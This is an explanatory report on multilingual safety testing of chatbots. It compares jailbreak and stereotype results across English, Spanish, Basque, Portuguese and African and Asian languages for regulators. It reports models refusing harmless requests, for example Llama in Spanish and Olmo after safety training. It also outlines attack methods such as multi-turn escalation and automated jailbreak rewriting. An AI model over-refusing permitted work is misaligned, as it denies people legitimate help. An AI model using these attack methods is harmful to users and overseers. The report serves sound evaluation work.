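Most of these tests send one message and grade one answer. Marx and Dunaiski also tested conversations in which the harmful aim emerges over several messages, and these attacks succeeded far more often. They took 55 conversations from a collection of successful jailbreaks, machine-translated the user's messages and sent them in order to each of the seven models. Success rates in English ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. They ranged from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili.

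This comparison favors a higher attack success rate in English, because people wrote the original conversations in English and the collection includes only those that worked. A lower rate in Kiswahili may mean that translation made the attacks less effective. Rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu were even lower, but the models also produced more irrelevant and garbled text in those languages.

Marx and Dunaiski then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and carry on the conversation themselves, adapting to what the model said.

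| Language | Machine-translated script | Native speaker | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |

Human testers raised the success rate by 15 points in English, more than in isiZulu or isiXhosa, even though English required no translation. This undermines the paper's conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor in whether a jailbreak succeeds. Much of the gain probably came from having a person who could change tactics. The gain also depended heavily on the tester. Success rates for individual isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, and only one person tested Kiswahili. A regulator that hired a single native-speaking tester could get a reassuring or an alarming result largely by chance.

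### English and Mexican Spanish on four models

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of English and Spanish. It uses 363 scenarios that 26 experienced red-teamers had written in US English for an earlier study, covering illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Every scenario used some form of jailbreak and had a text-only version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated the prompts into Mexican Spanish without adapting the content to Mexico, and a third checked the translations.

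Between October 2025 and January 2026, Ford and colleagues sent every version to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni, and got 2,904 answers in each language. Nine native speakers of US English rated all the English answers and nine native speakers of Mexican Spanish rated all the Spanish ones, on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. The attack success rate is the share of the 52,272 ratings that were above 1.

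| Model | English | Mexican Spanish | Credible difference in harm ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | No |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% | Yes, less harmful in Spanish |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% | Yes, less harmful in Spanish |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% | No |
| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% | – |

A difference is "credible" here if the statistical model's 95% interval for it excludes zero. On average the models did better in Spanish, the opposite of what the 2023 studies would suggest. Their ranking also changed between languages, with Pixtral Large the most vulnerable in English and Qwen Omni the most vulnerable in Spanish.

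No constant factor can correct for this. Suppose a regulator has only the English rates and knows that Spanish rates are on average 0.81 times as high (22.6 divided by 27.8). Multiplying by 0.81 gives predictions of 41% for Pixtral and 25% for Qwen, but the actual rates are 32% and 36%. Any other positive factor would also leave Pixtral's predicted rate above Qwen's, as would any formula that turns a higher English rate into a higher Spanish rate. The regulator would have to know how each model's rate changes between the languages, which requires testing each model in Spanish.

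A Mexican agency choosing between Qwen and Pixtral on their English scores would pick Qwen, which was much less vulnerable in English but slightly more vulnerable in Spanish. English scores would also favour Claude over GPT-5, although the two were level in Spanish. Qwen and Pixtral swapped places at the bottom of the ranking mainly because Pixtral did much better in Spanish than in English, since the increase in Qwen's vulnerability could be chance.

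### Why the rates fell in Spanish

Ford and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, in which developers use human feedback, mostly on English answers. They argue that this ties a model's safety to English phrasing. They report that attacks relying on wording were less effective in Spanish than in English, while attacks relying on a harmful image were more effective, and infer that the two kinds of failure have separate mechanisms.

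The Spanish attacks worked less well than the English ones, which is hard to reconcile with this account. They should have worked better if the model had learned to recognise manipulative phrasing in English but not in Spanish. A simpler explanation is that skilled English speakers wrote the prompts to be persuasive in English, and direct translation lost some of that persuasiveness. Ford and colleagues reply that a poor cultural fit would weaken every kind of attack equally. But translation changes the words in an attack and not the photographs, so attacks that depend on wording should weaken most.

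The estimated gain for harmful images also doesn't establish that they succeeded more often in Spanish than in English, because the gain is relative to a different type of attack, in which the image contains text. Across all prompts with images, the success rate fell from 26.7% in English to 22.6% in Spanish.

No one rated answers in both languages, so the two panels may have drawn the line between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful" in different places. Ford and colleagues argue that a more lenient panel would lower every model's rate and couldn't reverse the order of two models, but that holds only if the models' answers are similarly spread along the scale. Suppose half of Pixtral's successes in English were only mildly harmful, while nearly all of Qwen's were serious. A panel that rated the mild answers "not at all harmful" would halve Pixtral's rate and barely change Qwen's, even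 if neither model behaved any differently. The result is especially sensitive to this because every rating above 1 counts as a success. Having both panels rate a shared set of translated answers would settle whether they applied the same standard, which can't be determined from the high agreement that Ford and colleagues found within each panel.

All four authors work for Appen, a company that sells data annotation, and they recommend that developers use native-speaking red-teamers and raters before release. They have a commercial interest in that advice, but they have published their ratings and analysis scripts, so others can check the numbers.

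The paper also reports that success rates fell in three of the four model families since the previous generation, with GPT-5 at 14.7% against 19.2% for GPT-4o. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o's is for English alone and GPT-5's averages English and Spanish. In English, GPT-5's rate was 18.1%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from adding Spanish to the average.

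These objections don't remove the practical problem for a buyer in Mexico. Nine Mexican raters judged Qwen's answers harmful more often than Pixtral's, a result that the English ranking of the same four models did not predict, whatever the cause.

### Translated and localised prompts on open models

Neuwinger and colleagues published the broadest of these experiments in October 2026. They ran the HarmBench requests through eight open models in up to 60 languages, using the templates that can fill the same sentence with generic or local terms. Averaged over all the languages, translation again raised the rate of unsafe answers for some models and lowered it for others. The American model Olmo-3.1-32B refused every original English request but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation.

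An average over 60 languages is a poor guide to results in Spanish. Olmo's rate was 25.8% in Albanian and 2.5% in Spanish. The table below shows Spanish results for the five models with the most noticeable failure rates, next to their results on English prompts made from the same templates. The last two columns show how often each model refused harmless requests of the same form.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, translated Spanish | Unsafe, localised Spanish | Harmless refused, English | Harmless refused, Spanish |
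|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 12.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 8.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 15.6% | 20.9% | 14.0% |

Llama refused many more harmful requests in Spanish, but it also refused more harmless ones, rejecting one in eight. Olmo and the two Apertus models, which come from a Swiss public project, refused fewer harmless requests in Spanish and answered more of the harmful translated ones. Switching to Spanish seems to have affected these four models' readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ford and colleagues did not test harmless prompts, so their results can't show whether GPT-5 and Pixtral improved in Spanish or just became more cautious.

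Local references in the prompts had no consistent effect in Spanish either. They doubled the unsafe rate of Apertus-8B and more than halved that of Apertus-70B, which is from the same developer.

The Spanish figures rely entirely on automated checks. Neuwinger and colleagues asked human experts to review a sample of prompts in 11 languages, but Spanish wasn't one of them. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often rejected a "harmless" label because the softened request still looked harmful to them. Some of the refusals in the table may therefore have been reasonable.

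Testing more variants also revealed more failures. Each HarmBench request had roughly 870 translated variants across the languages. Olmo had refused all 200 original requests, but it gave an unsafe answer to at least one variant of each. When the researchers scored only one variant of each template, they missed about half of the templates that could produce a failure.

### Whether multilingual safety training helps

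Neuwinger and colleagues then used their prompts to train smaller models. They first trained each model on examples of good refusals and of good answers to harmless requests, then on pairs of its own answers, one better than the other. The training data covered 44 languages, including Spanish.

The share of unsafe answers to the multilingual HarmBench prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The gains were nearly as large in 16 languages that the training did not include, which is encouraging for countries whose languages developers are unlikely to cover individually.

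After the training, Olmo refused 19.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.7%, while Llama's rate barely changed. Both models also got worse at school-level maths problems, with Llama's score falling from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues attribute some of this to the quality of the general training data they mixed in, so a developer with better data might see smaller declines.

The large gains are on prompts made by the same template process as the training data, although from different English requests. Results on outside tests were weaker. On a separate multilingual test of toxic text, both models did slightly worse than before, with Llama going from 4.4% to 6.1% and Apertus-8B from 4.7% to 5.8%. A developer who reported only the first kind of test would overstate the safety gains to a regulator.

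### What constant wording can show

When requests are translated, comparing a model's two answers to each request is more useful than comparing the totals for each language. In Ford and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same success rate in English and Spanish, but it could still have failed on different scenarios in each. A developer trying to fix the model would want a list of the requests it refused in English but answered in Spanish, and a regulator could reasonably ask for that list.

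The design is weaker as a measure of how vulnerable a model is to attacks by Spanish speakers. English speakers came up with the prompts, and in some collections the prompts had already worked in English. Red-teamers in Mexico City or Lima would write different prompts and might find weaknesses that translated ones wouldn't reveal. Ford and colleagues found that results varied more between scenarios than between models, so a new set of scenarios could change the rates considerably.

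Translated prompts can't test for harms that have no English original, such as the Korean deposit fraud. Adding local names to them helps only a little. In Neuwinger and colleagues' automated check, only 27% of the HarmBench templates had a suitable local reference, because nothing on the local list fit the situations in the rest.

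## Tests written for a particular country

Several research groups have looked for the frauds, rumours, insults and taboos that matter in a particular country and written prompts about them in the local language, instead of adapting an English list of harms. XL-SafetyBench, by Choi and colleagues, is the most useful of these tests for comparing Spain with the United States.

### How XL-SafetyBench builds its prompts

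Choi and colleagues pair each of ten countries with one language. The countries are the United States (English), Spain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan, India (Hindi), Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (Arabic). Each pair has 450 jailbreak prompts and 100 everyday requests that contain a cultural or legal mistake.

The jailbreak prompts for each country are based on 50 harms in five categories: crime, self-harm and dangerous advice, hate, socioeconomic conflict, and political misinformation. Each category has five harms that are the same in every country, such as phone scams, and five that are specific to the country. A language model with web search proposed ten candidates per category for the country-specific harms, based on local laws and documented problems. A second model screened the candidates, two native speakers rated those that remained, and the five with the best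 average ranking went into the test.

Even harms with the same English name can differ between countries. The Korean and Emirati lists both include abuse of migrant workers. The Korean prompts concern the permit system that brings workers to farms and small factories, while the Emirati prompts concern *kafala*, the sponsorship system that covers many South Asian domestic workers.

For each harm, one model drafted 16 requests in the country's language, another model narrowed them to four, and native speakers chose the final three by ranking them. Requests about harms shared across countries also include local details, so a request about a phone scam might name a local bank or messaging app. This produced 150 plain harmful requests per country.

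An automated attacker then rewrote each request as a jailbreak, revising it until a "probe" model gave a harmful answer. It did this separately for three probes: GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Keeping one successful attack per probe gives three versions of each request, or 450 prompts in total.

The native speakers had all lived in their country for at least 15 years. They usually agreed on yes-or-no checks, such as whether a request sounded natural, but only moderately on how specific a harm was to their country. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that two university graduates are also a small sample of a country's opinion.

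### Results for the United States and Spain

In spring 2026, Choi and colleagues ran the prompts on ten leading models, instructing them to reply in the country's language. The table shows the attack success rates, as graded by GPT-5.2.

| Model | United States, English | Spain, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 55.8% |
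| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| **Average** | **34.5%** | **48.3%** |

Grok had by far the largest gap. It gave unsafe answers to 14 of the 450 American prompts and 217 of the Spanish ones, and that increase accounts for about a third of the difference between the two averages. Claude Opus went from 18 unsafe answers to 19. An agency in Madrid that saw only the American results would have thought the two models were about equally safe. As in the Mexican Spanish experiment, the size of the change depended on the model, but here nearly all the changes were for the worse.

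The rates are high partly because of how Choi and colleagues chose the prompts and graded the replies. Every prompt had already worked against a probe model, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all attacks by Spanish users would succeed. The grader also counted partial or indirect guidance as unsafe, even when the reply contained nothing directly harmful.

The comparison between countries has a more serious weakness. Spain's 450 prompts are not translations of the American ones, so they may be harder. Each country's prompts are also in only one language, so the results can't show whether a model did worse because the prompts were in Spanish or because they were about Spain.

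Weaker comprehension of Spanish is unlikely to explain Spain's attack success rate, which was the third-highest of the ten countries. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ten models averaged 87.7% in Spanish, their best result in any language except English (89.2%). They did worse in Turkish (84.5%), but the attack success rate in Türkiye was only 39.1%.

The probe models could also have distorted the gap. If they were easier to attack in Spanish, the attacker would have stopped at a weaker prompt, and the Spanish rates would understate the problem. If the attacker wrote more effective prompts in Spanish, the rates would overstate it. Nobody can tell from the published rates which of these happened.

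The probes may also affect how the models rank. All three probes came from OpenAI or Google, which also made four of the ten models in the table, and an attack that works on one model is probably more likely to work on others from the same company. This may explain some of Claude's advantage, but it can't explain all of it, because Meta and Mistral supplied no probes either and their models failed almost every time.

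Comparing models within Spain is more reliable than comparing Spain with the United States, because every model received the same Spanish prompts. With 450 prompts, chance can move a rate near 50% by about five points either way. GPT-5.4, Grok and Gemini 3.1 Pro were therefore roughly level in Spain, while Qwen and the two Claude models were clearly less vulnerable.

### Mistakes that a local would notice

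Each country has 100 cultural scenarios that test something other than refusal, with five scenarios for each of 20 sensitivities. In each scenario, a user asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions in passing a plan that would cause offence or break the law. In the Turkish set, for example, a user plans to throw away bread, which many people in Turkey consider disrespectful. Other scenarios involve restrictions on photography or online speech.

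A good answer helps with the task and points out the problem. The cultural sensitivity rate measures how often this happens, leaving out irrelevant replies:

Cultural sensitivity rate = relevant replies that recognise the problem ÷ all relevant replies

The ten models averaged 69.5% for the United States and 47.2% for Spain, and all of them did worse on Spain. GPT-5.4 scored 85% for the United States and 57% for Spain, and Grok scored 56% and 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on Spain, but each missed the problem in about a quarter of the scenarios.

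The models often failed to apply rules that they could identify when asked directly. Choi and colleagues found that, on average across the ten countries, the models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time when it was in a short, direct question, but 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a longer request. Grok's rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. A ministry that tested a chatbot with a quiz about Spanish customs would therefore overestimate how well the chatbot handles real requests.

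To separate the effect of language from that of country, Choi and colleagues translated the scenarios for seven countries into English and ran them again. Scores for Spain, France and Germany fell by between 0.9 and 6.3 points, so the Spanish language doesn't explain why Spain scored 22 points below the United States. The models may have less information about Spain, or may be less likely to include it in their answers, or the scenarios for Spain may be harder. The same experiment with the jailbreak prompts would help explain Grok's results, but Choi and colleagues don't report one.

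A low attack success rate is a poor predictor of how a model will do on the cultural scenarios. Among the seven models whose developers don't release the weights, the correlation between the two scores was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A Spanish agency would need to test separately whether a chatbot refuses to help with fraud and whether it warns a user who is about to break a local law by accident.

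### Models that look safe because they do not engage

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models from nine of the countries, three from each. The leading international models almost always engaged with the request, even when they refused it, but several of the local models often did not. The table gives examples, each tested on its own country's prompts. The last column leaves out irrelevant and incoherent replies.

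| Model | Unsafe | Did not engage | Refused | Unsafe share of replies that engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 89% |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35% |
| Iberian-7B (Spain) | 32.9% | 27.1% | 40.0% | 45% |
| ALIA-40B (Spain) | 93.3% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 95% |
| RigoChat-7B (Spain) | 95.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 97% |

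Param2 refused only about one in 32 of the Indian prompts, and when it engaged with a prompt, it nearly always gave an unsafe answer. Its attack success rate was still only about half that of GPT-5.4, which gave unsafe answers to 48.7% of the prompts. A more capable version of Param2 with the same safety training could easily have a much higher attack success rate, because it would understand more of the requests.

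CroissantLLM had the lowest rate of all 27 local models. It also scored 21.6% in French on a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. About a fifth of the jailbreak prompts were too long for it to process, and Choi and colleagues left these out of its results.

Across the 27 models, attack success and non-engagement had a correlation of −0.81, partly because a reply that doesn't engage can't count as a successful attack. The results for individual models are better evidence that a low attack success rate can come from failure to engage. Seven local models had attack success rates below 35%, and four of them failed to engage more often than they refused. Sarvam-105B's fairly low rate, by contrast, came from real refusals.

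Spain's own models performed poorly. ALIA is a Spanish government programme to build public language models for Spanish and the country's co-official languages. Choi and colleagues report that its 40-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 93.3% of the Spanish jailbreak prompts and detected the problem in only 2% of the Spanish cultural scenarios. RigoChat and Iberian-7B detected it in none. Training with a focus on Spanish evidently wasn't enough for these models to detect problems involving Spanish customs and laws. Their size may be part of the reason, since larger local models tended to do better.

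A ministry in Madrid might prefer ALIA because its weights are public and no foreign developer controls it. Both help with testing, but judging by these results, the ministry would have to add most of the protection itself.

### Red teaming in Spanish and Basque

An earlier study found problems in a smaller ALIA model. *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models* (Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes two three-hour sessions in February 2025 in which ten people from the universities of Seville and Mondragon tried to draw biased or unsafe answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and ALIA's Salamandra 7B. The testers had lists of topics but wrote their own prompts and changed tactics according to the replies.

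Testers held 670 conversations, 590 in Spanish and 80 in Basque, and judged 254 of them (37.9%) to contain a biased, unsafe or otherwise inappropriate answer.

| Model and language | Conversations | Failures on bias | Failures on safety | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, Spanish | 349 | 21.6% | 35.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek R1, Spanish | 60 | 11.1% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| Salamandra, Spanish | 181 | 39.1% | 54.2% | 43.1% |
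| Salamandra, Basque | 80 | 54.5% | 83.3% | 67.5% |

The reported rates range from 29.5% for o3-mini to 50.6% for Salamandra, but Salamandra's figure combines Spanish and Basque. Its rate in Spanish alone was 43.1%, so the gap between the models is smaller than that range. There were only 60 conversations with DeepSeek because its servers were busy for much of the sessions.

Salamandra did much worse in Basque than in Spanish. However, only the three testers from Mondragon used Basque, so some of the difference may come from who was testing. They didn't try the other two models in Basque, so their results can't show whether o3-mini would also have been less safe.

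The testers also noticed problems that only someone who follows Spanish politics would think to look for. Salamandra seemed to favour Ciudadanos, a centrist party that had almost disappeared, and discussed corruption cases differently depending on which of the two main parties was involved. It sometimes made unproven criminal accusations against the government.

The testers spent about 60 hours in total and completed roughly 11 conversations an hour. A small agency could manage that, but the results would be hard to repeat because another ten people would write different prompts. A second person checked the conversations marked as failures, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch harmful answers that the first tester missed.

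### Stereotypes in Latin American Spanish

Questions about Spain's parties and customs are of little use for testing a chatbot in Bogotá. *SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,156 Spanish prompts about Latin American stereotypes, many of them based on popular sayings about women, poor people, and Black and Indigenous people. The prompts about migrants draw on hostile social media posts.

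A prompt might describe a theft with two people nearby, one Venezuelan and one Colombian, and ask who did it. The model can choose either person or answer that there isn't enough information, which is correct in the ambiguous version. Another version adds facts that show who did it. Each prompt also has a positively worded question, which helps distinguish a model that follows the stereotype from one that tends to pick the same group whatever the question.

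Robles and colleagues combine accuracy and the direction of the errors into one score:

Bias score = ± √[(1 − accuracy)² + (T − O)²]

T is the share of answers with errors that harm the stereotyped group, and O is the share with errors that harm the other group. The score is positive if the errors mostly harm the stereotyped group. If a model is right 70% of the time, with 25% of its answers harming the stereotyped group and 5% harming the other, its score is √(0.30² + 0.20²), or about 0.36. A perfect model scores 0, but a model with 30% errors split evenly between the groups would still score 0.30 without favouring either.

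The study tested six models, all from 2024 or early 2025. In ambiguous situations, every model scored worst on prompts about migrants. GPT-4o mini had a bias score of 0.006 for gender and 0.514 for xenophobia. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the scores were 0.206 and 0.431, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash they were 0.037 and 0.285. When the prompt included the facts, the xenophobia score moved closer to zero for five of the six models.

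Nearly all the gender prompts (666 of 684) were adapted from BBQ, an American test. None of the xenophobia prompts were, because BBQ's stereotypes about migrants mostly concern Asian and Middle Eastern nationalities in the United States. An evaluator who used only the adapted prompts would have found GPT-4o mini nearly free of bias and missed its worst category. It's unclear how much of the difference between gender and xenophobia comes from the prompts being written locally, since models might also do worse on migration than on gender in an American test.

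The xenophobia prompts are also relevant to Peru. Robles and colleagues cite an Amnesty International report in which 67% of Peruvians expressed negative views of Venezuelan migrants. Other parts of the test are more specific to Colombia, such as surnames common among Black Colombians and contrasts between the Caribbean coast and the central highlands. A Peruvian version would need different surnames and regions.

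*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, by Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, presents 4,789 associations between groups and stereotypes, contributed by 83 participants and covering 15 Latin American countries. An evaluator would still have to turn these associations into test prompts, but could use the Peruvian ones to write prompts for Peru without starting from a US list.

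*LatAm-RT*, a set of 284 red-teaming prompts in Latin American Spanish, addresses how much local detail a test needs. The prompts cover four areas of risk, including fraud and political misinformation, at three levels of localisation, each more culturally specific than the last. If a model's failure rate rose from one level to the next, that would be evidence that local detail was worth the extra work. The set is small for this purpose, because an even split would put about 24 prompts at each level in each area, and one answer would change the failure rate by about four percentage points.

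### Which groups a model protects in Portuguese

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, looked at whether a model protects everyone equally. Their paper, *Safety Is Not Universal*, presents MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 jailbreak prompts that try to make a model produce hateful text about one of 16 groups. Of these, 17,980 are in Portuguese and the rest are in English.

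Brito and colleagues started from separate English and Portuguese collections of hate speech instead of translating one into the other, because insults often lose their meaning in translation. They point out that a reference to watermelons can be a racist slur in American English but carries no offence in Portuguese. A language model then combined each hateful statement with a fictional setting and one of four types of jailbreak.

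They ran the prompts on 14 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The share of attacks that a model resisted varied by up to 42% depending on which group the prompt targeted. This variation appeared in both languages and was greater in larger models. An average rate for "hate speech" could therefore look acceptable to a Brazilian regulator even if the model protected, say, people with disabilities much less than other groups.

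MiJaBench is better suited to comparing groups than languages. Only six of the 16 groups appear in both the English and Portuguese halves, and one of them, native peoples, refers to different populations in Brazil and the United States. The Portuguese half also adds immigrants and elderly people, so the two overall averages reflect different mixes of victims as well as different prompts.

Competitions can produce more local prompts than a small research team can. The African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge, backed by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, produced 4,216 verified tests. Evaluators can use a collection like this to check whether a new model repeats known failures. To estimate how often a model fails, they would also need to know how many unsuccessful attempts the contributors made.

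### What local tests add, and what they cost

Matched experiments in Asia give the best evidence that local content can raise failure rates. *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* compared a direct translation of each English prompt with a version adapted to the local culture, in Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer. The adapted prompts had a higher attack success rate in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 percentage points on average. All four models were small and open, so the figure may not apply to leading commercial ones.

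This seems to conflict with the finding by Neuwinger and colleagues that generic and local terms drew unsafe answers about equally often. But they changed only a few words in each sentence, while the Asian study adapted the prompts more thoroughly. Thorough rewriting can also make a prompt more persuasive for reasons unrelated to culture, which may account for some of the 9.3 points.

XL-SafetyBench gives weaker support for the idea that models are worse at resisting attacks that seek local harms. Across ten countries and ten leading models, attacks seeking country-specific harms succeeded 45.3% of the time on average, against 44.2% for harms shared across countries. Choi and colleagues note that the shared harms also had local details, which would narrow the gap. Even so, the result suggests that a model that resists requests to help with phone scams will often resist requests to help with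 housing-deposit fraud too.

The better argument for local tests is that they cover failures that translated tests miss, even if models don't fail local tests more often. Examples include Salamandra's accusations against the Spanish government and GPT-4o mini's bias against migrants in Latin America. The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluations may need to be adapted to local norms, regulations and infrastructure as well as translated.

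Tests written for a particular country, like any native-authored prompts, are harder to compare with English ones. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy by separating the structure of an attack from its cultural content, so that an evaluator can keep the structure and fill in different content for each country. This would make prompts for Spain and Peru more alike, though one country's content might still be more sensitive than the other's.

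An evaluator could also translate in the opposite direction, by writing prompts about Peru in Spanish, translating them into English and running both versions. The content would stay the same, so any difference in the results would come from the language or the translation. Choi and colleagues also plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

Peru could choose a chatbot just by running each candidate on the same Peruvian prompts and comparing the results. It would also need a comparable English test if it wanted to show a developer that Peruvians were getting less protection than Americans.

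## Why safety behaviour changes with language

A regulator who finds that a chatbot is less safe in Spanish than in English still needs to know why, because the fix depends on the cause. Researchers usually consider four causes. The developer may have done most of its safety training in English, in which case it should add training in Spanish. The model may understand Spanish poorly, which safety training alone won't fix. The translator may have changed the meaning of the prompts, so the test is at fault rather than the model. Or a prompt may use a concept that means something else in another culture, and someone who knows the country would have to rewrite it.

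An attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. Researchers have tried to separate them by fitting statistical models to many graded answers and by examining the calculations inside a model as it reads a request.

### A statistical model of unsafe answers

Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford, used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly from the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. In their version the AI model is the pupil, and a safe response is a correct answer:

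P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ (theta) is the model's general level of safety.
- δ (delta) is how much safer or less safe that model is in a given language than in English.
- β (beta) is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is how much harder the language makes prompts in general, for every model.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language.
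- α (alpha) is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50% and 3 becomes about 95%. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero for it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model responds safely to one harmful Spanish prompt only half the time. Normally θ is 2, β is 0.5, α is 2 and the other terms are zero, so the probability of a safe response is σ(2 × 1.5) = σ(3), or 95%. It falls to 50% if the part in square brackets drops from 1.5 to 0, which a change in any of four terms could cause.

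| Cause | Change | This model, same prompt in English | This model, other prompts in Spanish | Other models, same prompt in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is weak everywhere | θ falls to 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| The model is weak in Spanish | δ falls to −1.5 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Spanish is hard for every model | γ rises to 1.5 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| This prompt is badly matched in Spanish | τ rises to 1.5 | 95% | 95% | 50% |

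The original result is 50% in every row, so only the other three columns distinguish the causes. An evaluator who tested one model on one Spanish prompt couldn't tell whether to retrain the model or correct the translation.

Even with all this data, the terms show where a failure occurs more clearly than why. A low δ could come from too little safety training in Spanish or from the model's poor comprehension of Spanish. If a translator made every prompt slightly milder, the effect would appear in the language term (γ), not the prompt term (τ).

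To separate γ from τ, Zhang and colleagues needed some prompts that were about equally difficult in every language, so they used a statistical test to choose 40. In simulations that resembled their real data, this method was more accurate than choosing at random, but it was less accurate than random when half of all prompts had become harder in translation and none had become easier. The split between γ and τ is therefore less certain than the raw rates.

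### What the Stanford data show

The study tested 16 commercial models, most of them at four randomness settings, giving 61 configurations. These produced about 1.9 million responses to the MultiJail prompts in ten languages.

Twenty-two configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. English is therefore not always the safest language. But different settings of the same model behave much alike, and when Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so a small difference could have made English its least safe language.

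They repeated the analysis on part of XSafety, another translated collection, and again found that 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53. But eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it, so the pattern seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model.

Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for why some models do worst in English. Prompts written in English may lose some of their force in translation, as may have happened in the Mexican Spanish experiment. The researchers reply that every model received the same translations, but only some model families did worst in English. Translation is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, but it could still contribute, because milder wording would make a large difference to a model that often complies in English and almost none to one that nearly always refuses.

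The finding that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ relies on automated quality scores. These agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings, so the true relationship could be stronger. However, the native speakers' ratings of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts also had almost no correlation with τ (−0.01).

Individual mistranslations mattered much more. The mistranslated request about hot-wiring a car had a τ of 8.2 in Bengali, and models responded safely only 43% of the time. The same prompt had one of the 15 largest values of τ in six other languages, including Italian. An English idiom can evidently cause errors in many translations. In Spain the idiom for hot-wiring is *hacer un puente* ("to make a bridge"), so a word-for-word translation into Spanish could easily be wrong too.

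The evidence for cultural mismatch is weaker. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned American institutions such as the FBI. In five, the request came across differently in the other culture, for example as less threatening or more formal. Zhang and colleagues call cultural mismatch a plausible factor. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the native speakers didn't review a comparison group of prompts with ordinary values of τ, where such gaps might be just as common.

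Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. τ tended to be higher for prompts about theft and weapons than for prompts about discrimination, but an evaluator who knew only the language and the topic could predict little about which prompts would fail.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether results from other languages can predict results in a new one. They left out one language at a time, fitted the formula to the other nine, and predicted the missing results. Given one safe and one unsafe response from the missing language, the formula rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time on average. A regulator could use this method to guess which models and prompts are riskiest in Spanish. The overall rate would still be unknown, because γ and τ for Spanish can only come from tests in Spanish.

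### How a model can represent harm and still comply

The Stanford study covered commercial models, whose developers don't let outsiders see the models' internal calculations. Researchers who want to study such calculations use open models, usually small ones.

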